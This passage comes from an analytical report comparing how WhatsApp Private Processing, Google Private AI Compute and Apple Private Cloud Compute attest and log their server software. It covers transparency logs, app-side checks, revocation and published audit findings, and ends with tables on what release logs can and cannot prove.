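| Virtual machine images and application containers | The binaries, if Meta considers the researcher eligible |
| Revocation lists | The lists |
| Identities of authorised host processors | The identities |
| Models | Only the hash |
| System prompts | Only the hash |

Each component has its own namespace, which works as a separate list within the log. The white paper lists 12 namespaces, including one for the Orchestrator's base image and one for the language model. Namespaces let a researcher follow one component without reading entries about the rest. They also keep a test build from passing as a production one, because the app accepts only proofs from the namespaces listed in its policy.

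Since the app rejects a server without Cloudflare's signature, Meta can't secretly run an unlogged image for users on its own. But Cloudflare signs each entry separately and gives it a running number, called an epoch, without linking it to earlier entries. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, its reviewers Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain that Cloudflare could give a monitor one signed hash for epoch 500 and later give a newcomer a different one. The two readers would have to compare every epoch to find the mismatch, and the revocation list alone should produce eight signatures a day, or 2,920 a year. If the log were a Merkle tree, they could compare a single root instead.

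Meta replied that an attack would need two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not depend on trusting any one outside party. A footnote in the October 2026 white paper confirms that the log is still not a Merkle tree. Apple's log has a stronger data structure, which makes it harder to rewrite than Meta's, but Apple keeps the log itself, while an outside party keeps Meta's.

### What the WhatsApp app checks

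Before it sends a message, the app opens an encrypted connection to an Orchestrator and receives a certificate that contains the attestation evidence. The app makes these checks:

- AMD's keys signed the processor's report, and the processor's firmware is recent enough.
- The report contains a hash of the server's public key, so the connection ends inside the attested machine.
- The report is tied to a nonce that the app chose for this connection.
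- Every component that the policy requires has a Cloudflare signature from the right namespace.
- None of those signatures has expired, and none of the components is on the revocation list.

If any check fails, the app sends no messages. The Orchestrator, rather than the app, examines the Predictors, using the same kind of evidence. The app can rely on the Orchestrator for this because Cloudflare's log includes the Orchestrator's software. The app also sends the Orchestrator its clock time and minimum firmware version. The Orchestrator compares both with its own values and uses the later time and the higher version, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to pass off an expired image by giving the wrong time.

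Software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU during start-up. If the GPU's report does not match NVIDIA's reference values, the virtual machine shuts down.

Expiry limits how long an old release stays acceptable. Meta issues a new base image about once a week, and in 2025 the app accepted an image for three weeks after Cloudflare signed it. Models last for months. Meta can block a faulty image before it expires by adding it to the revocation list. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, the virtual machines refresh their copies daily, and each signature on a list lasts 24 hours.

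Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at 12:00 on Monday, and Meta revokes an image at 12:05. A dishonest host can keep presenting the noon list, and the app will accept the revoked image until the list expires at 12:00 on Tuesday. The 24-hour expiry also means that if Cloudflare could not sign anything for a full day, every list would expire and the app would refuse to connect. Meta decides what goes on the list, so revocation protects users against an intruder or a rogue engineer but not against Meta itself.

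### Models and prompts that outsiders cannot read

Researchers can see from the logged hashes when Meta changed a model or a system prompt, but not what changed. Meta says these private components contain no code. This matters for confidentiality because a file of weights alone shouldn't be able to send messages anywhere.

Hess and colleagues also found a flaw in how Meta hashed these components. The hash covered the contents of each file, in the order of the file names, but not the names themselves. If a folder held one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones, someone could rename the files so that the virtual machine used the wrong prompt for long conversations. The hash would not change as long as the files stayed in the same order. The summary of the Trail of Bits report lists this problem as resolved, but the detailed review of the fixes lists it as unresolved. Hashing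 the whole folder as one archive, including the file names, would fix it.

Approved software may also send data out by design. When web search is on, the model can write a search query from the user's prompt and send it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits this to five queries of 100 characters per prompt and does not attach the user's identity. Up to 500 characters per prompt could therefore leave the protected machine while every attestation check passed. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off.

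### What two reviews found in 2025

Trail of Bits reported 28 findings. By August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a separate review by the security company NCC Group, lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one open and accepted the risk of the other four. The table covers the findings most relevant to attestation and the log.

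| Problem | What it allowed | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No nonce in the attestation | Reuse of one stolen connection key with any number of users | Fixed |
| Log signatures that never expired | Use of an old image with known faults | Fixed |
| Unchecked namespaces | Use of a malicious image from an unwatched test log | Fixed |
| An unmeasured start-up file from the host | The host's code running inside an approved virtual machine | Fixed |
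| Unmeasured hardware tables from the host | The kind of attack that BadAML demonstrated | Fixed |
| No check of the GPU's report | A false GPU that copied data | Fixed |
| Any AMD processor accepted | Use of a key extracted from a machine outside Meta | Partly fixed |
| Images that outsiders cannot rebuild | Hidden changes between source code and binary | Partly fixed |
| File names missing from hashes | Rearranged model or prompt files | Not fixed |
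| No link between log entries | A rewritten history, with Cloudflare's help | Not fixed |

Two of these problems concern freshness, in different senses. Without a nonce, the app could not tell whether a server's evidence was new. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which engineers buy an AMD server, boot the genuine image on it, and extract the private key for its connections. They need to do this only once. They then place an ordinary computer between Meta's gateway and the real servers. That computer presents the old evidence, then reads and forwards every request without users noticing. Meta now includes a nonce, a random number from the app, in each report, so old evidence no longer passes the check.

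Both companies found that, because there was no expiry date, a newly started server could present new evidence for old software. The app would accept even an image with a known fault because that image had once been logged. Expiry dates now prevent this.

A fresh nonce does not prevent a relay attack. In the October white paper's design, the server still presents its evidence during the handshake, the arrangement that Sardar and colleagues criticise.

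Tying the evidence to Meta's own machines has proved harder. In 2025 the app accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor, and keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online. Meta responded by logging a hash of each authorised processor's certificate. Meta also records the identity a host presents when it first joins, and watches for changes. Hess and colleagues rated this a partial fix because outsiders can't confirm that a logged processor is in Meta's data centre, or that nobody extracted its key before it joined. Meta says a future design will allow cryptographic verification of its hosts.

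Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs included device identities. A few weeks later, researchers published physical attacks on AMD and Intel processors, which make that judgement look optimistic. Meta's list of processors does not stop an insider who attacks one of the listed machines.

Reproducibility is the other partial fix. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who replaces the bootloader with one that compares only the first four bytes of each 32-byte hash. This bootloader would pass ordinary tests, and Meta would log its measurement with the rest of the image. The developer could then generate variants of a malicious start-up file until the hash of one began with the right four bytes. This would take about four billion attempts, which is easy for a modern computer.

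Meta now builds its images automatically from recorded source code, so one developer can no longer slip in such a change unseen, which gives Meta better assurance about its own releases. Outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete images in August 2025, and in the 2026 white paper Meta commits to releasing binaries but not to making its builds reproducible. Researchers may also get a binary late, because when an image contains a security fix that Meta has agreed to keep confidential, Meta typically releases the binary within 90 days. An image that expired after three weeks could be out of use for 69 days before anyone outside Meta saw it.

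### Evidence that WhatsApp users can keep

WhatsApp lets users save reports on their own requests, which are the closest thing in the three services to a history of individual machines. Once a user turns the feature on, the phone can produce a file with each request and response, the processor's signed report, AMD's certificates, and Cloudflare's signatures with their times and epochs. The file covers every protected machine that handled the data.

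If researchers discovered in June that an image from April leaked messages, a user with saved reports could check whether that image had processed any of their messages. Each report shows what a machine attested when it handled one person's request. It is not a boot record, and it doesn't show what the machine ran an hour later. Only the user holds these reports, so a regulator that wanted to examine the service more broadly would have to collect them from many people.

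### Google's internal verifier

Google launched Private AI Compute on 11 November 2025. Yagnik (2025) presented it in *Private AI Compute* as a way to use Gemini models in the cloud while keeping data private to the user. The models run on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and the servers that receive and route requests run in protected environments on ordinary processors.

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed the system for NCC Group over about 100 working days. They describe a check that works quite differently from Apple's and Meta's:

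1. The server that will receive the request sends its attestation evidence to Borg Prime, the system that manages all the jobs on Google's network.
2. Borg Prime checks the evidence and, if it passes, gives the server a signed token.
3. The server shows the token to Keystore, which holds the service's private key.
4. Keystore uses that key on the server's behalf, so the server can read what the phone sends.

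The phone has the matching public key built in. It relies on Borg Prime and Keystore to refuse any unapproved server, and doesn't compare the server's measurements with a log. Google's launch brief says the system compares each node with internal reference values and doesn't connect if the comparison fails. Google is therefore both the operator and the verifier.

The design protects users well against a single dishonest employee, because Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs each have separate controls. Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data would be exposed to outsiders only if Google, as an organisation, decided to expose it. Google could have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that copied every request, and the phone would not detect this.

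They call this power unavoidable because whoever designs the chips could always build in a way to take the data. That is true of the chips, but it doesn't justify leaving the software check to Borg Prime. Apple also designs its own chips, and its devices still refuse software that isn't in a log. If Pixel phones did the same, Google would have to alter its hardware or log the malicious release to take the data, and both are harder to do quietly than issuing a token.

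Google publishes hashes of its server binaries in a ledger before the binaries handle traffic. An outsider who obtained a binary could confirm that Google had listed it. But since the phone doesn't require a match with the ledger, the ledger can't prove that a given request went to a listed binary.

The procedure for tracing a binary back to its source code was still in development when NCC Group examined it, and had several gaps:

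- Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, which only Google could grant.
- The instructions did not explain how to validate the keys that sign approvals, so a check could pass with an attacker's key.
- The sample settings skipped the check that an approval was in Rekor and left it to the auditor.
- Some configuration files that affect security might not have been in the log.

NCC Group also left AMD's confidential computing platform and the phone apps out of its review, so its favourable verdict doesn't cover every part of the path from phone to model.

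Google described the launch as a first step and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both phone and server, commission more audits, open more code and binaries to inspection, and pay researchers for faults they found. It also submitted an early proposal for a standard to the IETF. A year later, Google does not appear to have announced that outsiders can inspect the evidence. Its work for Apple shows that it can open a host system to outside inspection, but does not show whether outsiders can inspect the servers behind Private AI Compute. An auditor could find out by asking Google for the evidence from one phone's session and whether the phone would reject a server missing from the ledger.

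### Approved releases instead of boot histories

All three companies log software releases, and Apple and Meta also list hardware, but none describes a public log entry for each server start. In the terms used for the 1,000-server provider, they anchor reference values and some enrolment records but not quotes or event logs.

A service that restarted 1,000 virtual machines for every weekly release would produce 52,000 boot records a year, or about 6.7 megabytes at the size of Sigsum's entries, so volume is not the obstacle. A likelier reason is that Apple's and Meta's designs need such records less. The device decides whether to trust a server before sending it anything, and the servers are supposed to keep nothing afterwards. Devices that worked correctly would have sent no data to a server that ran altered software for a weekend.

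Apple and Meta can therefore support a claim about a whole period without boot records. If every device refused unlogged software from July to September, no user's data went to unlogged software in those months, whatever else the servers may have run. The claim fails if someone had a stolen hardware key, relayed another machine's evidence, or found a fault in the devices' checks. Google can make the same claim only by relying on its own verifier.

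Suppose researchers discover in June that a logged WhatsApp base image from 4 April leaked messages. If phones accept an image for three weeks, they would have stopped accepting this one on 25 April, so the log limits the possible exposure to that period. But Meta issues images weekly, so about three were valid on any given day. The log can't show which of them handled a particular request or which machines ran the faulty one. A provider with anchored boot records could list those machines and the dates they ran it.

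Boot records also matter when no customer devices connect to the servers in question. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a developer's servers ran only approved training software all summer. Customers' phones don't send private messages to those servers, so they can't enforce the rule by refusing to connect. A release log would show only what the developer was allowed to run.

| Claim | What a release log supports when devices enforce it |
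|---|---|
| The server that receives this request runs logged software | Yes, at the time of the connection |
| Every user's device accepts the same releases | Yes, if readers can rule out a split view |
| The logged software keeps no prompts | Only after someone has examined the software |
| No user's data went to unlogged software last summer | Yes, if the devices' checks and the hardware keys were sound |
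| Server 7 ran release R on 12 May | No |
| No server ran anything else last summer | No |

A hospital that bought such a service could fill part of the gap itself. Its software already receives signed evidence from each server before sending any data. If the software saved that evidence and put a hash of each day's collection in an outside log, the hospital would have a dated record of every machine state it had relied on. The record would not show what those machines did between the hospital's connections, but the hospital would not have to request it from the provider.

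| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company logs | Every software release and, on Google Cloud, the hardware | Software, models, prompts, revocation lists and host identities | Hashes of server binaries |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| Who checks a server before data goes to it | The user's device | The WhatsApp app, then the Orchestrator for the other machines | Borg Prime, inside Google |
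| Public record of individual boots | None described | None described, but users can save evidence about their own requests | None described |
| What outsiders can inspect | All binaries within 90 days, some source code, and research tools | Binaries for eligible researchers, but not models or prompts | Published hashes, with deeper checks only if Google grants access |
| What happens when a check fails | The device does not encrypt data for that server | The app sends nothing, and a virtual machine with a suspect GPU shuts down | The server gets no token and cannot read requests |
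| Main weakness in the evidence | Apple keeps its own log, with no outside witness named | The log's entries are not linked, and outsiders could not rebuild the images in 2025 | Google verifies its own servers |
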